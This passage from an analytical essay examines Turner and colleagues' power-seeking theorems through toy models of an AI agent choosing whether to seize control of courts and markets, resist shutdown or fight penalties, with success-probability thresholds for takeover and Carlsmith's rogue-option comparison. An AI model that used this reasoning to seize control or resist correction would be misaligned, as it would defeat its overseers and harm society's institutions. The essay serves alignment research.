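which requires γᵈ to be above 0.7. The agent therefore needs a discount rate of at least about 0.965 if the seizure takes 10 steps, and about 0.996 if it takes 100. A rate of 0.99 is enough for the shorter seizure but not the longer one.

A step can stand for a second or a year, so we can't tell how patient an agent is from its discount rate alone. At a rate of 0.99, a reward loses half its weight in about 69 steps, which could be just over a minute or most of a human lifetime. The condition on γᵈ requires that rewards arriving when the seizure is complete count for at least 70% as much as rewards now, however long a step is.

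This calculation compares average values, not how many reward functions favour each option. When the averages are equal, only about 44% of reward functions favour seizing control over keeping institutions. For half of them to favour it, γᵈ must be about 0.79, which requires a discount rate of about 0.977 when d is 10 steps and 0.998 when it is 100. The averages favour control at a lower discount rate because the agents that gain from seizing it gain more, on average, than the others would lose.

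The result also depends on what the agent gives up while it tries to seize control. If it got no reward until the struggle was over, γᵈ would need to be at least 0.875 for control to have the higher average value. However, an agent might be able to keep using courts and markets as before while it prepared. It would then lose nothing by waiting, and control would have the higher average value at any discount rate above 0.

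### Rewards that imitate patience

In their 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues show how to take any reward function and discount rate between 0 and 1 and construct another reward function that has exactly the same optimal policies at a different rate. This result limits how much we can expect to protect institutions by building short-sighted agents.

Suppose an agent can go directly to an end state worth 0.9, or pass through a stopover worth 0 to an end state worth 1. With γ at 0.99, it takes the longer route. With γ at 0.1, it goes directly to the nearer end state. But if the stopover is worth 89, the nearer end state 81 and the further one 90, the agent takes the longer route even with γ at 0.1. In effect, the construction adds the value of what comes later to the reward for each state on the way.

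A short-sighted agent could therefore carry out a long seizure of control if each step were itself rewarded. Few reward functions drawn at random would reward every step, but developers might accidentally create one that does if they rewarded an agent for visible progress, such as gaining access to more accounts.

### Just below a rate of 1

Real agents might be very patient without having a discount rate of exactly 1. POWER changes smoothly with the discount rate all the way up to 1, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER than another at a rate of 1 also does so at rates close enough to 1. How close depends on the world. In the delay example, the rate must be above 0.965 when seizing control takes 10 steps, and above 0.996 when it takes 100.

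Smoothness does not directly determine which action is optimal, because an action can lead to more POWER and still be optimal for fewer reward functions. Turner and colleagues show that the probability of an action being optimal converges to a limit as γ approaches 1. They leave for future work the connection between theorem 6.13 and optimal behaviour at rates near 1. Their conjecture that patient agents would gather resources at others' expense is about these rates.

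An older result by the mathematician David Blackwell closes part of the gap. For any one reward function, optimal policies stop changing once γ is high enough. If no two long-run outcomes tie for best, the agent then reaches the same outcome as an average-reward agent. A reward function has only finitely many reshuffled versions, so above some rate the optimal policies for all of them have stopped changing. The majority in theorem 6.13 therefore carries over to rates just below 1.

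The discount rate γ above which an agent seizes control depends on its reward function, and no single rate below 1 is high enough for every reward function that favours control. Suppose an agent's favourite outcome under control is worth 1, its favourite outcome with institutions is worth 0.995, and seizing control takes one extra step with no reward. The agent seizes control only if γ is above 0.995. If the two outcomes were worth 1 and 0.9999, γ would have to be above 0.9999. Such close values are rare when reward functions are drawn at random, so the theorem is probably a good guide for very patient agents, although it gives no figure for how patient they have to be.

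### Simulations of a single agent

Edouard Harris, with support from Simon Suo, ran simulations to see which positions have the most POWER at different discount rates. At each step, their agent can stay in its grid cell or move to a neighbouring one, unless a wall is in the way. They drew each cell's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then computed the optimal policy for the resulting reward function. They repeated this for many reward functions to estimate the POWER of every cell.

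On an open three-by-three grid, the centre had more POWER than the corners. Every cell is at most two steps from the centre, while the furthest cell from a corner is four steps away.

The effect of patience was clearer in a maze. At a discount rate of 0.01, POWER depended almost entirely on how many cells the agent could reach on its next move. It was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it was roughly equal at all junctions. At a rate of 0.99, a junction's position in the whole maze mattered too. The agent had more POWER at a junction within seven steps of every cell than at one with the same number of exits that was at least ten steps from the bottom right corner. Harris and Suo also tried rates between these two and found that as the rate rose, POWER became concentrated in fewer and more central cells. They found the same pattern in a larger, irregular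 grid of 220 cells.

This concentration is relative. The colours on the maps run from the lowest POWER to the highest at each discount rate, so a map can show a strong contrast when the differences are tiny. In a corridor of only three cells, the middle cell has more POWER than either end by

(1 − γ)/8 − (1 − γ)²/24

This is about 0.083 at a rate of 0.01 but only about 0.001 at a rate of 0.99. The central cell is still the best position, but a patient agent gains very little from being there, because it can always walk back. In the ten-outcome example, where the agent can't change branches, the 0.11 gap between control and institutions doesn't shrink as γ rises.

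Harris also writes that POWER always increases with the planning horizon. This is true in his grids, where the agent can stay in any cell, but not at the left-hand end state in the world with three exits.

The simulations measured how useful each position would be on average, not where agents with particular goals went. The grids also contain no institutions. A central cell might be compared to a clearing house that handles most payments, but an agent could benefit from a clearing house either as a customer or by taking it over, and the model doesn't distinguish between the two. Harris suggests that patient agents might compete for the few central positions, though he says single-agent simulations can't support firm conclusions about this. Gladstone AI, which he co-founded, has released the simulation code.

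In reply to a reader, Harris said he would expect a superintelligent agent that wants only paperclips to gather POWER first, perhaps by turning the Earth into computing hardware, which would also be useful to agents that wanted thumbtacks or pencils. The agent would then use that POWER to make paperclips, closing off its other options. He called this story hypothetical and proposed testing it on a small scale by plotting an agent's POWER at each step toward its goal.

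The result of such a test depends on the discount rate. With γ at 0.5, an agent that walks from one end of the three-cell corridor to the other has a POWER of about 0.70, then 0.75, then 0.70, so its POWER rises before it falls. A fully patient agent has a POWER of 0.75 in all three cells.

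## How symmetry and the counting of outcomes change the prediction

Patient agents in the ten-outcome example tend to seize control because the branch where they seize control has six end states and the branch where they preserve institutions has three. The theorems support a prediction like this only when one branch contains a relabelled copy of the other. Whether this condition holds depends on what the analyst counts as a separate outcome.

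### The exact condition

Each option that Turner and colleagues compare is a record of discounted visits to each state. One set of options contains a copy of another if a single relabelling of the states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one. The relabelling may only swap pairs of states or leave states unchanged.

The world with three exits shows how this works. Call the left-hand end state L1 and its neighbour L2, and call the two right-hand end states R1 and R2. With γ at 0.5, the records are:

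| Start | What the agent does | Discounted visits |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Stays | 2 to L1 |
| L1 | Alternates | 4/3 to L1, 2/3 to L2 |
| R1 | Stays | 2 to R1 |
| R1 | Alternates | 4/3 to R1, 2/3 to R2 |
| R1 | Moves to R2 and stays there | 1 to R1, 1 to R2 |

Swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns both left-hand records into right-hand ones. The last record has no counterpart on the left, because the agent can't stay in L2. The right-hand state therefore allows copies of both left-hand records, plus the last record.

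The relabelling has to work in pairs because the proof requires it both to give the larger branch the rewards that made the smaller one attractive and to leave the smaller branch with nothing better than the larger branch had before. Suppose end states A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 3, and we are comparing A with B. Swapping the rewards of A and B puts B ahead. If we instead move A's reward to B, B's to C and C's to A, B is worth 2 but A is worth 3, so A is still ahead.

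### Orbits and "at least half"

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all its versions. It has 3,628,800 members if the ten end states all have different rewards, but only ten if one end state is worth 1 and the others 0.

Turner and colleagues compare the count to a vote, with each version counted for the branch that does strictly better under it. Versions in which the two branches tie are not counted. By the swapping argument, the larger branch gets at least as many votes as the smaller one. It therefore does at least as well as the smaller branch in at least half of the versions that are counted. It also does at least as well in every tie, so it does at least as well in at least half of the whole orbit.

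Ties alone can satisfy that guarantee. Suppose one of the ten end states is worth 0 and the rest are worth 1. Wherever the 0 falls, the agent can get a reward of 1 either by keeping institutions or by seizing control. The two options tie in all ten versions, so seizing control does "at least as well" for most reward functions, but an agent with one of these goals has no reason to prefer it.

An analyst who doesn't know the reward function can apply the same method to a probability distribution over reward functions. The orbit then contains every relabelled version of that distribution. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, relabelling the states leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the orbit has only one member. A result that holds for at least half of the orbit must then hold for that member, so the larger branch is at least as likely to be optimal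 as the smaller one.

The vote gives every version equal weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some versions than others.

### From one half to three-quarters

Several separate swaps produce a stronger tendency than one, as in the Pac-Man example with three outcomes. In an appendix, Turner and Tadepalli extend this result to the world with three exits, where shutdown is one of four end states. Shutdown's reward can be swapped with the reward of any of the other three, so each version in which shutdown is strictly best corresponds to three different versions in which another end state is best. Therefore, in at least three-quarters of every orbit, an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward does at least as well by avoiding shutdown.

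If the larger set contains n separate copies of the smaller one, its share is at least n/(n + 1). Each swap must leave the other copies unchanged, since otherwise two swaps might produce the same version and the proof would count it twice. In the ten-outcome example, control contains two separate copies of the branch with institutions, so its share is at least two-thirds when the two are compared. If control had only five end states, it would contain just one whole copy, and the guaranteed share would fall to one half. With independent rewards, the agent would still choose control over institutions in five cases out of eight.

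The shares become much more lopsided when the larger set contains many copies of the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that immediate death might be optimal for Pac-Man under only one in a million reward functions, which would require 999,999 other lasting endings. Large ratios arise easily when outcomes are combinations of smaller choices. Suppose an agent can set 20 on-off switches if institutions stay in place and 30 if it seizes control, and each combination is a separate end state. Seizing control then leads to 1,024 times as many end states, and its guaranteed share is over 99.9%.

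Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same guarantees hold for an agent that seeks the lowest reward, and for several kinds of agent that choose partly at random. In the ten-outcome example, an agent that always chooses its least favourite end state seizes control in 60% of cases, and so does an agent that picks an end state at random.

### How the count decides the direction

Swapping the 3 and the 6 in the ten-outcome example reverses the prediction. An analyst can also reverse it without changing anything about the world.

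| How the analyst counts end states (kept, wrecked, control) | Institutions kept | Institutions wrecked | Control seized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 6: the original numbers | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 6, 1, 3: the 3 and the 6 exchanged | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 30, 1, 6: each outcome with institutions in ten variants | 81% | 3% | 16% |
| 30, 10, 60: every outcome in ten variants | 30% | 10% | 60% |

In the third row, the ten variants might differ only in which city houses the highest court. The agent can do the same things as before. Agents now keep institutions in 30 cases out of 37 because the analyst described one branch in more detail and assumed that a goal might reward each detail separately.

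Describing every branch in equal detail restores the original shares, as in the last row, but there is no neutral test for equal detail. A lawyer could list hundreds of possible constitutions and treat rule by an AI agent as a single outcome. A physicist could count arrangements of matter, and would probably find more of them in whichever branch gave the agent more matter to arrange.

Whether agents care about the details should settle the matter. If an agent gives all ten variants of an outcome the same reward, they count as one for that agent, and the original figures apply. If some agents give each variant an independent reward and the rest don't distinguish between variants, keeping institutions becomes more common than seizing control once the first group makes up about 32% of agents.

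How outcomes are described changes the prediction even for an agent's own survival. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each of three moments, and the first press decides whether it lives. If it dies, the later presses have no effect. If outcomes are sequences of presses, four lead to death and four to survival, so each is best for half of goals. If outcomes are what the agent observes, and every later press has a visible effect, there is one outcome for death and four for survival, so survival is best for 80% of goals.

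### Dreamland

Thorstad bases an objection on this dependence on description. He takes the world with three exits and replaces its single shutdown state with a network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. It does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room. Entering it is then optimal for most reward functions, whatever the discount rate. For example, suppose Dreamland has 97 states, the agent can stay in any of them, and the two rooms have only three end states in total. A fully patient agent with independent uniform rewards then enters Dreamland with 97% probability.

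Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems can respond in two ways, and that each weakens their case. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. But then designers could remove the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland, and a danger with such an easy remedy is a poor basis for predicting catastrophe. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and would value them similarly. He has considerable sympathy for this reply, but he thinks defenders who make it must abandon the counting argument. If an agent would treat a huge network much as it treats a single shutdown state, the fact that shutdown is only one state doesn't show that the agent would avoid it.

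Accepting that agents would enter Dreamland is hard to defend, because an agent that wants paperclips gains nothing from a thousand ways to count sheep. The other reply requires defenders to give up less than Thorstad suggests. Instead of counting states, they can count only the differences that matter to an agent's goal. Dreamland then counts as roughly one outcome, as shutdown did, and the rooms count as several if they differ in ways that matter to the goal.

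However, this reply requires evidence about what goals depend on, which the model of the world can't provide. The same question arises for takeover. If the six end states under control in the ten-outcome example differ only in the way the states in Dreamland do, they count as one outcome, and agents would keep institutions in 60% of cases and seize control in 20%.

### Goals that attach to features

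Counting differences instead of states makes sense because nobody could choose a separate reward for each of a trillion states. Designers instead reward features of the world, such as points scored or goods delivered. A simple reward function multiplies the amount of each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Reassigning the weights among the features produces the different versions of the function.

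Turner and Tadepalli give an example from *Montezuma's Revenge* in which the agent's final reward depends on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets it holds. In the first room, the agent can only pick up a key or pick up nothing. If it leaves, it can finish with just a sword, just a torch or just an amulet. Swapping the key's weight with that of any of these three items turns a goal that favours the key into one that favours leaving. At least three times as many versions of the goal therefore favour leaving as favour staying.

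If every screen could have its own reward, the ratio would be much larger, because the agent can reach far more screens by leaving. Describing the goal by its features weakens the tendency in this game but doesn't reverse it. In other worlds it could strengthen the tendency, since a branch with few states may contain most of the features.

The symmetry between states carries over to features if relabelling the states has the same effect as relabelling their features. For example, if each end state leaves the agent with one kind of good, swapping the end states that yield land and patents has the same effect as swapping "land" and "patents" in the description. The swapping argument then applies to the feature weights just as it did to separate rewards.

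Coordinate features can break the symmetry. Suppose an agent's reward depends only on its final position on a map, with one weight for each coordinate. In one layout, going up leads to (0, 1), while going right lets the agent finish at (1, 0) or (2, 0). Swapping the coordinates turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), which the agent can reach by going right, so going right does at least as well as going up in at least half of every orbit.

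In another layout, going left leads to (−1, −1) and going right leads to (1, 1). Swapping the coordinates changes neither position, so swapping an agent's weights doesn't change which way it goes. An agent with weights of −2 and −1 goes left in both versions, and an agent with weights of 2 and 1 goes right in both. Neither direction does at least as well as the other for most versions of every goal, so the theorems make no prediction.

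Many measures of institutions resemble this second layout. Suppose a goal depends only on changes in public trust and in the independence of judges, where keeping institutions scores (1, 1) and seizing control scores (−1, −1). Agents that give both features positive weight keep institutions, and agents that give both negative weight seize control. Adding a thousand more end states that follow from seizing control, all with the same scores, would not change this. To predict what an agent would do, we would have to know whether its two weights add up to a positive or a negative number.

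### When control contains a copy of institutions

In the theorems, any end state can serve as a relabelled version of any other, so a set of six paperclip designs could contain a copy of a set of three legal systems without including any courts or markets. In a world without chance, where the agent only chooses which end state to settle in, the condition requires only that there be enough end states.

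Randomness makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose a market is calm two-thirds of the time and in crisis for the rest. An exact copy under control would need a pair of states that the agent visits in the same proportions. If control instead produces a 70% to 30% split, swapping the values of the states may not make the agent prefer control. For example, if calm is worth 0, crisis 1, and each state under control 0.32, institutions average 0.33 and control averages 0.32. If calm and crisis swap values with the 70% and 30% states respectively, institutions average 0.32 and control averages 0.30, so the agent keeps institutions in both versions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their condition hard to satisfy, and they leave the study of "almost similar" sets of outcomes to future work.

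An exact copy is sufficient for the swapping argument but not necessary. Suppose control lets the agent choose one of two conditions and hold it forever, while institutions keep alternating between calm and crisis. There is no exact copy here, but the argument still works because the better of two rewards is never lower than their average. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, the agent prefers control in about 70% of cases. The absence of an exact copy therefore does not show that agents would leave institutions alone.

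Even with an exact copy, we couldn't be sure what real agents would do, because designers don't choose among reshuffled goals at random. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Researchers could look for evidence that a copy exists and that training can produce the swapped goals. To look for a copy, they could simulate an economy, fix the list of features in advance, and record which combinations of features an agent could sustain under enforced rules and which it could sustain after taking over. Turner and colleagues have released code that calculates POWER and the probability that an action is optimal in small deterministic environments. If splitting or merging a few outcomes reversed the result, the result would be no basis for a forecast.

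To test whether goals can be swapped, researchers could train one group of agents in the simulation on a reward earned only by trading lawfully, and another on a reward earned only by taking over. If both groups learned their goals equally well, the training method would allow the swap. If only the first group did, the cause might be a lack of ability. Turner and Tadepalli describe this problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where DQN, an older learning method, never got even the first key, so no choice of weights could have taught it to leave the room. Go-Explore, a better method, can explore far more of the game. A test that found no takeover among weak agents might likewise find it among stronger ones.

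## How reversibility changes the prediction

In the ten-outcome example, the agent picks one of three branches and can't go back. Many real choices are easier to reverse. A government can repeal an emergency decree, and a firm that has taken over a port can return it. If an agent can undo a seizure of control, it can seize control without ruling out the futures in which institutions survive.

### A limit on POWER when the agent can go back

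Proposition 5.5 of Turner and colleagues covers two states that an agent can move between in one step, in either direction and with certainty. The POWER of the two states differs by at most

(highest possible reward − lowest possible reward) × (1 − γ)

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. If γ is 0.5, the limit is 0.5, which rules out very little.

The proof uses the fact that an agent in the worse state can move to the better one in one step and then do whatever it would have done from there. By the formula for delays in the section on the discount rate, the worse state's POWER is at least (1 − γ) times the average reward of the better state, plus γ times the better state's POWER. The shortfall is therefore at most (1 − γ) times the gap between the better state's POWER and its average reward, and that gap can't exceed the range of rewards.

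In the original ten-outcome example, control has 0.11 more POWER than institutions. If the agent could switch between the two in one step, the gap would be at most 0.01 when γ is 0.99.

The same reasoning covers changes that take d steps, with (1 − γᵈ) replacing (1 − γ) in the bound. Suppose an agent can seize control in one step but needs 100 steps to hand it back, and γ is 0.99. Control can then have at most 0.01 more POWER than institutions, but up to 0.63 less. So a patient agent can lose a lot of POWER, but can't gain much, from an act that is quick to do and slow to undo. With γ at 0.9999, the loss is at most about 0.01, even with the 100-step return.

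For the limit to apply, the agent must also be certain of getting back. It could try again if a failed attempt to hand over control left everything as it was, but the limit wouldn't apply if a failed attempt might permanently destroy the institutions.

### What proposition 6.9 requires

Proposition 6.9 is the 2021 theorem about two actions available in the same state, where the futures that follow the larger action contain a relabelled copy of those that follow the smaller one. It has two conclusions, and each has its own condition about what the agent can reach:

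- The larger action tends to lead to more POWER, provided the agent can't return to the starting state after taking the smaller action.
- The larger action tends to be optimal, provided the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of them (or an action with identical effects) in the starting state.

The first condition requires only that the agent be unable to reverse the smaller action. Otherwise, the agent could take the smaller action, reverse it, and then take the larger one, losing only some time. If wrecking institutions is the smaller action, it has to be final, but the condition allows the agent to reverse a decision to keep them.

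The second condition excludes indirect routes. Suppose an agent in the ten-outcome example can keep institutions for a while and then return to the original choice. Keeping institutions then lets it eventually reach the states where it has control. It can also reach those states by seizing control at the start, which is a third action, so the condition fails when we compare keeping institutions with wrecking them. The proposition still implies that keeping them tends to give more POWER than wrecking them, but it no longer implies which is more often optimal.

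For fully patient agents, the paper describes a simpler case in which two actions at a fork lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and one set contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger set then tends to be optimal and to give more POWER. Turner and colleagues write that "such forks seem reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions". Irreversibility keeps the two sets separate. If an agent can come back from one branch, it can also reach everything in the other, so the sets overlap.

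### Three variants of the ten-outcome example

We now let the agent go back from some of the branches. It is again fully patient, and the ten end states have independent uniform rewards. The states along the way carry no reward, so the agent gains nothing by cycling through them.

| What the agent can undo | POWER after keeping institutions | POWER after wrecking them | POWER after seizing control |
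|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original example) | 3/4 | 1/2 | 6/7 |
| Only keeping institutions | 10/11 | 1/2 | 6/7 |
| Only seizing control | 3/4 | 1/2 | 10/11 |
| Everything, including settling in an end state | 10/11 | 10/11 | 10/11 |

In the second row, keeping institutions gives the most POWER, because the agent can still reach all ten end states. But 60% of agents still finish in control, because their favourite end state is there. They could keep institutions for any length of time first without lowering their long-run average reward, so at a discount rate of exactly 1, keeping institutions is an optimal first move for every agent. At any lower rate, the delay reduces their discounted reward, so these agents go straight to control.

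The third row reverses the ranking and gives the same POWER as the earlier case, in which the agent could rebuild institutions after seizing control. Here the agent can hand control back after seizing it, but if it keeps institutions, it can't seize control later. This could happen if a new law were about to bar the agent permanently from the markets it works in. The law would take effect if the agent left institutions alone, but not if it seized control. As in the earlier case, the figure depends on the assumption that no outcome requires unbroken independence.

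In the last row, POWER is the same everywhere, so it gives no ranking. If wrecking institutions were the only act that couldn't be undone, keeping them and seizing control would both have a POWER of 10/11, compared with 1/2 for wrecking them. POWER would then count against wrecking institutions, but it wouldn't distinguish a society with independent institutions from one the agent controls.

The share of agents that finish under control is 60% in every row, because it depends on the number of end states. The ranking by POWER depends on which act is irreversible. That ranking directly predicts behaviour only for an agent that has to make its first move before it learns its rewards. In the original example, such an agent always seizes control. In the second row it keeps institutions and expects to gain about 0.05. In the third row it seizes control and expects to gain about 0.16, and in the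 last row it has no preference.

### Ofer's objections

In 2021 and 2022, a forum commenter called Ofer argued with Turner about which worlds the theorems cover. Ofer claimed that they don't apply in states where the agent can take a reversible action, meaning it can later return to the same state. He or she also claimed that they may not apply where the map of states contains cycles, and generally don't apply where actions have random results.

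One of Ofer's examples is a one-way street. At each stop, a car can park or drive on to the next, but it can never go back, and the last stop amounts to shutdown. If there are five stops with independent uniform rewards, a fully patient driver has a POWER of 5/6 at the first stop and 1/2 at the last. Parking at the first stop preserves the most POWER, but driving on is better for four-fifths of the possible reward assignments.

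Turner accepted this description of the example. He replied that the theorem about end states still gives the right answer, since only one in five drivers finishes at the last stop. The rule about forks doesn't apply because a parked car can still reach every later stop, so parking and driving on don't have separate outcomes. He agreed that the paper should have stated this rule more clearly.

#### Reversible actions

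Ofer's claim about reversible actions holds for forks but not for all the theorems. Consider an agent that can either enter permanent shutdown or go to a workshop, where it can stay forever or return to the start. Going to the workshop is reversible, but both conditions of proposition 6.9 hold. The agent can't return from shutdown, and it can leave the start only by taking one of these two actions. Swapping the labels of the workshop and shutdown gives the copy that the proposition requires. The proposition applies, so going to the workshop tends to be optimal.

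#### Cycles

A cycle doesn't by itself put a world outside the theorems either. In the world with three exits, the agent can alternate between two states in either room, and Turner and colleagues apply their results there. But cycles can cause trouble, as Ofer said they may. Theorem 6.13 requires that the end states being compared don't appear in any other long-run pattern that could be uniquely best. In the last row of the table, an agent could alternate forever between an end state and the entrance to its branch, and some reward functions would make this best. The theorem doesn't cover a comparison of the end states in that row, so the 60% figure comes instead from counting them and assuming that the states between them carry no reward.

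Ofer also pointed out that no relabelling works when only the less powerful option leads to a cycle of a certain length. Suppose that preserving institutions lets three parties take turns in government, each in office a third of the time, and that seizing control allows no such pattern. If that rotation could be uniquely best, the options available after seizing control don't include a copy of everything available with institutions in place, even if they include a million end states. An analyst could leave the rotation out of the comparison, but the result would then cover only some of what the agent can do by preserving institutions.

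#### Random results

Ofer's strongest objection is that chance can break the proof that most reward functions favour survival. In a version of Pac-Man where at least one ghost always moves at random, dying at once leaves the game on one known final screen for ever. If Pac-Man survives, no policy can guarantee a particular final screen, because the screen shows where the ghosts are. The proof needs some future in which he survives to be an exact copy of immediate death, and in this game there isn't one.

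The conclusion may still be true when outcomes are random. Suppose Pac-Man can die now or take one of two routes, each with its own two equally likely final screens. If the reward for each outcome, including death, is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, surviving is best in about 62% of cases. That is still a majority, though lower than the 67% if each route led to one known screen.

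Ofer asked Turner for an example of a world where every move involves randomness and the main claim applies. In one simple example, an agent picks one of three markets, and on every step its market is calm with probability 2/3 and in crisis with probability 1/3. The three markets are identical, so by theorem 6.13, agents tend to finish in the second or third market rather than the first. The example works only because the probabilities match exactly, which they rarely would in real institutions. Ofer's objection is therefore correct for most realistic cases, though not for every random world.

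More broadly, Ofer complained that the paper never describes in simple terms which worlds its main claim covers, or explains why results about those worlds are useful. Turner agreed that the explanation could be clearer, but defended the theorems' usefulness by saying he could apply them to almost any environment he wanted to reason about, apart from limitations he had already acknowledged. This is evidence that the theorems helped him think, but the environments he chose may not be typical of the world in which AI agents will operate.

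### When the world keeps a record

Whether an agent can undo something also depends on what counts as the same state. Ofer imagined adding a log of all the agent's past actions to the description of the world. Nothing else changes, but no state can recur, so every action is irreversible and the map of states becomes a tree. If the agent always has the same number of actions and the reward of every state is drawn independently from the same distribution, every state in the tree has the same POWER. POWER therefore doesn't rank the states in this world, just as it doesn't when the agent can undo everything.

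Ofer thought it made no sense for a log that affects nothing to remove the tendency to seek power. Turner agreed that POWER would be equal, but said this follows from drawing goals at random over the enlarged set of states, since most such goals depend on what is in the log. The original predictions hold again if the agent's goals don't depend on the log.

Turner's post *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* adds that an analyst isn't free to choose the states. Once we know how an agent represents its situation and its actions, the tendencies of optimal policies are "not subjective". On this view, if an agent seizes a court and then restores it, the court returns to its old state only if the agent's representation leaves out the seizure. An agent with a memory or access to a newspaper archive would represent the restored court differently from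 the original.

For such agents, almost nothing is strictly reversible. If their goals give any weight to the court's unbroken independence, handing the court back does not undo the seizure.

### Shutdown and restarts

In the forum discussion, Turner said he focused on survival because it automatically meets the condition that outcomes be separate. An agent that has shut down can't do anything else. The 2021 paper assumes this by modeling shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, but operators can switch real systems back on.

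In the textbook world with eleven end states, fully patient agents avoid permanent shutdown under 10/11 of reward functions. If operators were certain to restart such an agent and nothing else changed, a temporary shutdown would not affect its long-run average reward, so it would have no reason to resist. The theorem would still imply that agents tend to avoid staying switched off forever, but it would not imply that they avoid being switched off.

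A less patient agent loses only a little from being off temporarily. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent restarts after ten steps with a POWER of 0.91. If the average reward during those steps is 1/2, its POWER at shutdown is about 0.87, compared with 0.50 if the shutdown were permanent.

If restart is likely but not certain, just as many agents avoid shutdown, but they have less to gain from it. Suppose an agent's favourite end state is worth 0.9 and staying off is worth 0.5. Permanent shutdown lowers the agent's expected value by 0.4, but shutdown with a 90% chance of restart lowers it by only 0.04. The agent still prefers to keep running, but it would no longer resist shutdown if resisting would reduce that value by more than 0.04, for example because a failed attempt might lead to something worse.

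The same calculation applies to penalties institutions impose. A court might suspend an agent's licence to trade for a month or revoke it permanently. A patient agent would lose little from the suspension but might lose a great deal from the revocation, so it would have much more reason to fight a court that could revoke its licence.

However, operators who shut down a misbehaving agent will usually want to change its goal before they restart it. If the new goal is unrelated to the old one, the restarted agent will pursue an end state that is random with respect to the old goal, and so worth 1/2 on average by that goal. Permanent shutdown has the same average value. The paper's assumption that shutdown is permanent is therefore a good approximation for an agent that expects such a change, even though the machine will run again. Operators could remove most of the agent's reason to resist by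 promising to restore it with its goal intact, but then they couldn't use shutdown to correct a bad goal.

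## What happens when institutions consist of other agents

In the model of Turner and colleagues, only one agent makes decisions. Everyone else is part of the world's fixed rules, including people who make decisions in reality, such as a court that revokes a licence or an operator who retrains a machine. The rules can include some reactions. For example, a court might freeze the agent's accounts with a 10% probability whenever the agent owes a fine. But the court can't learn that the agent's goal has changed and adjust its behaviour.

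This limits the swapping argument, because swapping two rewards changes what the agent wants and leaves the rest of the world as it was. Real people would watch an agent more closely if it wanted to run the country than if it wanted to file tax returns, so some futures might be open only to the agent that wanted to file tax returns. The theorems therefore can't show when seeking POWER disempowers other agents, which Turner and colleagues say they "do not yet formally understand".

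### A seizure that can fail

In the ten-outcome example, every attempt to seize control succeeds. Suppose instead that people resist, so an attempt succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in permanent shutdown. As before, the agent is fully patient, and the reward of each end state, now including shutdown, is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. Success is then worth 6/7 on average (the best of six draws), failure 1/2 (a single draw) and keeping institutions 3/4 (the best of three). An attempt has the higher average value if

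6p/7 + (1 − p)/2 > 3/4

which requires p to be above 0.7. Even if success gave the agent unlimited options, its average value could rise only from 6/7 to 1, the highest possible reward, and the threshold would fall only to 0.5.

Other assumptions change the threshold more.

| Assumption | Success probability above which an attempt has the higher average value |
|---|---|
| The original numbers | 0.70 |
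| Success brings unlimited options | 0.50 |
| After success, the agent can still reach all ten original end states | 0.61 |
| Shutdown is always worth 0 | 0.88 |
| Institutions lead to twelve end states instead of three | None is high enough |
| A failed attempt leaves the agent where it started | 0 |

The last row matters for the design of institutions. If a court reverses an attempted takeover but imposes no further penalty, the agent loses nothing by trying, however unlikely it is to succeed.

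These thresholds compare averages. When p is 0.7, only about 45% of reward functions favour an attempt over keeping institutions, and p has to reach about 0.78 before half of them do. A quarter of reward functions favour an attempt even if it is certain to fail, because they assign shutdown a higher value than any outcome with institutions. If shutdown is always worth 0, only 23% favour an attempt when p is 0.7.

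### The best alternative to going rogue

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar comparison in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He thinks people often appeal to instrumental convergence too vaguely, and that he did so himself in earlier work. An agent may have some reason to seek power and still have better reasons not to. To predict its choice, he compares its best rogue option, meaning its best plan for gaining power in ways nobody intended, with its best option that doesn't involve going rogue. Besides the chance of success, the comparison depends on four things:

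- Satisfaction: how good the agent finds its best non-rogue option.
- Ambition: how much it values the power it would gain.
- Inhibition: how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power.
- Failure aversion: how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she has to live abroad under a false identity, so the money is worth less to her than it would be at home. She may also dislike lying and stealing, fear prison, or like her job.

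In the ten-outcome example, satisfaction is 3/4, ambition is 6/7, a failed attempt is worth 1/2 and inhibition is zero. If the agent disliked the attempt itself enough to subtract 0.05 from its value, the required success probability would rise from 0.70 to 0.84. Adding one end state under institutions would have the same effect, because it would raise satisfaction from 3/4 to 4/5. An inhibition above about 0.11 would rule out the attempt on average even if success were certain.

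Carlsmith distinguishes "motivation control", which shapes what an agent wants, from "option control", which shapes what it can do. He thinks discussions of AI safety focus too much on extreme versions of each, such as agents we could trust with any amount of power. Societies combine the two to prevent crime, by making it hard to get away with and teaching children that it's wrong.

The comparison becomes simpler if an agent can take over the world easily and in many ways. It then has little reason to fear failure, and it can probably find a way that doesn't violate its inhibitions. Its choice then depends only on whether it prefers having taken over to its best alternative. Carlsmith considers such an advantage worryingly plausible, especially if AI develops very quickly, but he thinks people may well be able to prevent it. An agent with this advantage would be close to having the near-absolute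 power for which the results in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* are most informative.

### The threat of shutdown as a reason to fight

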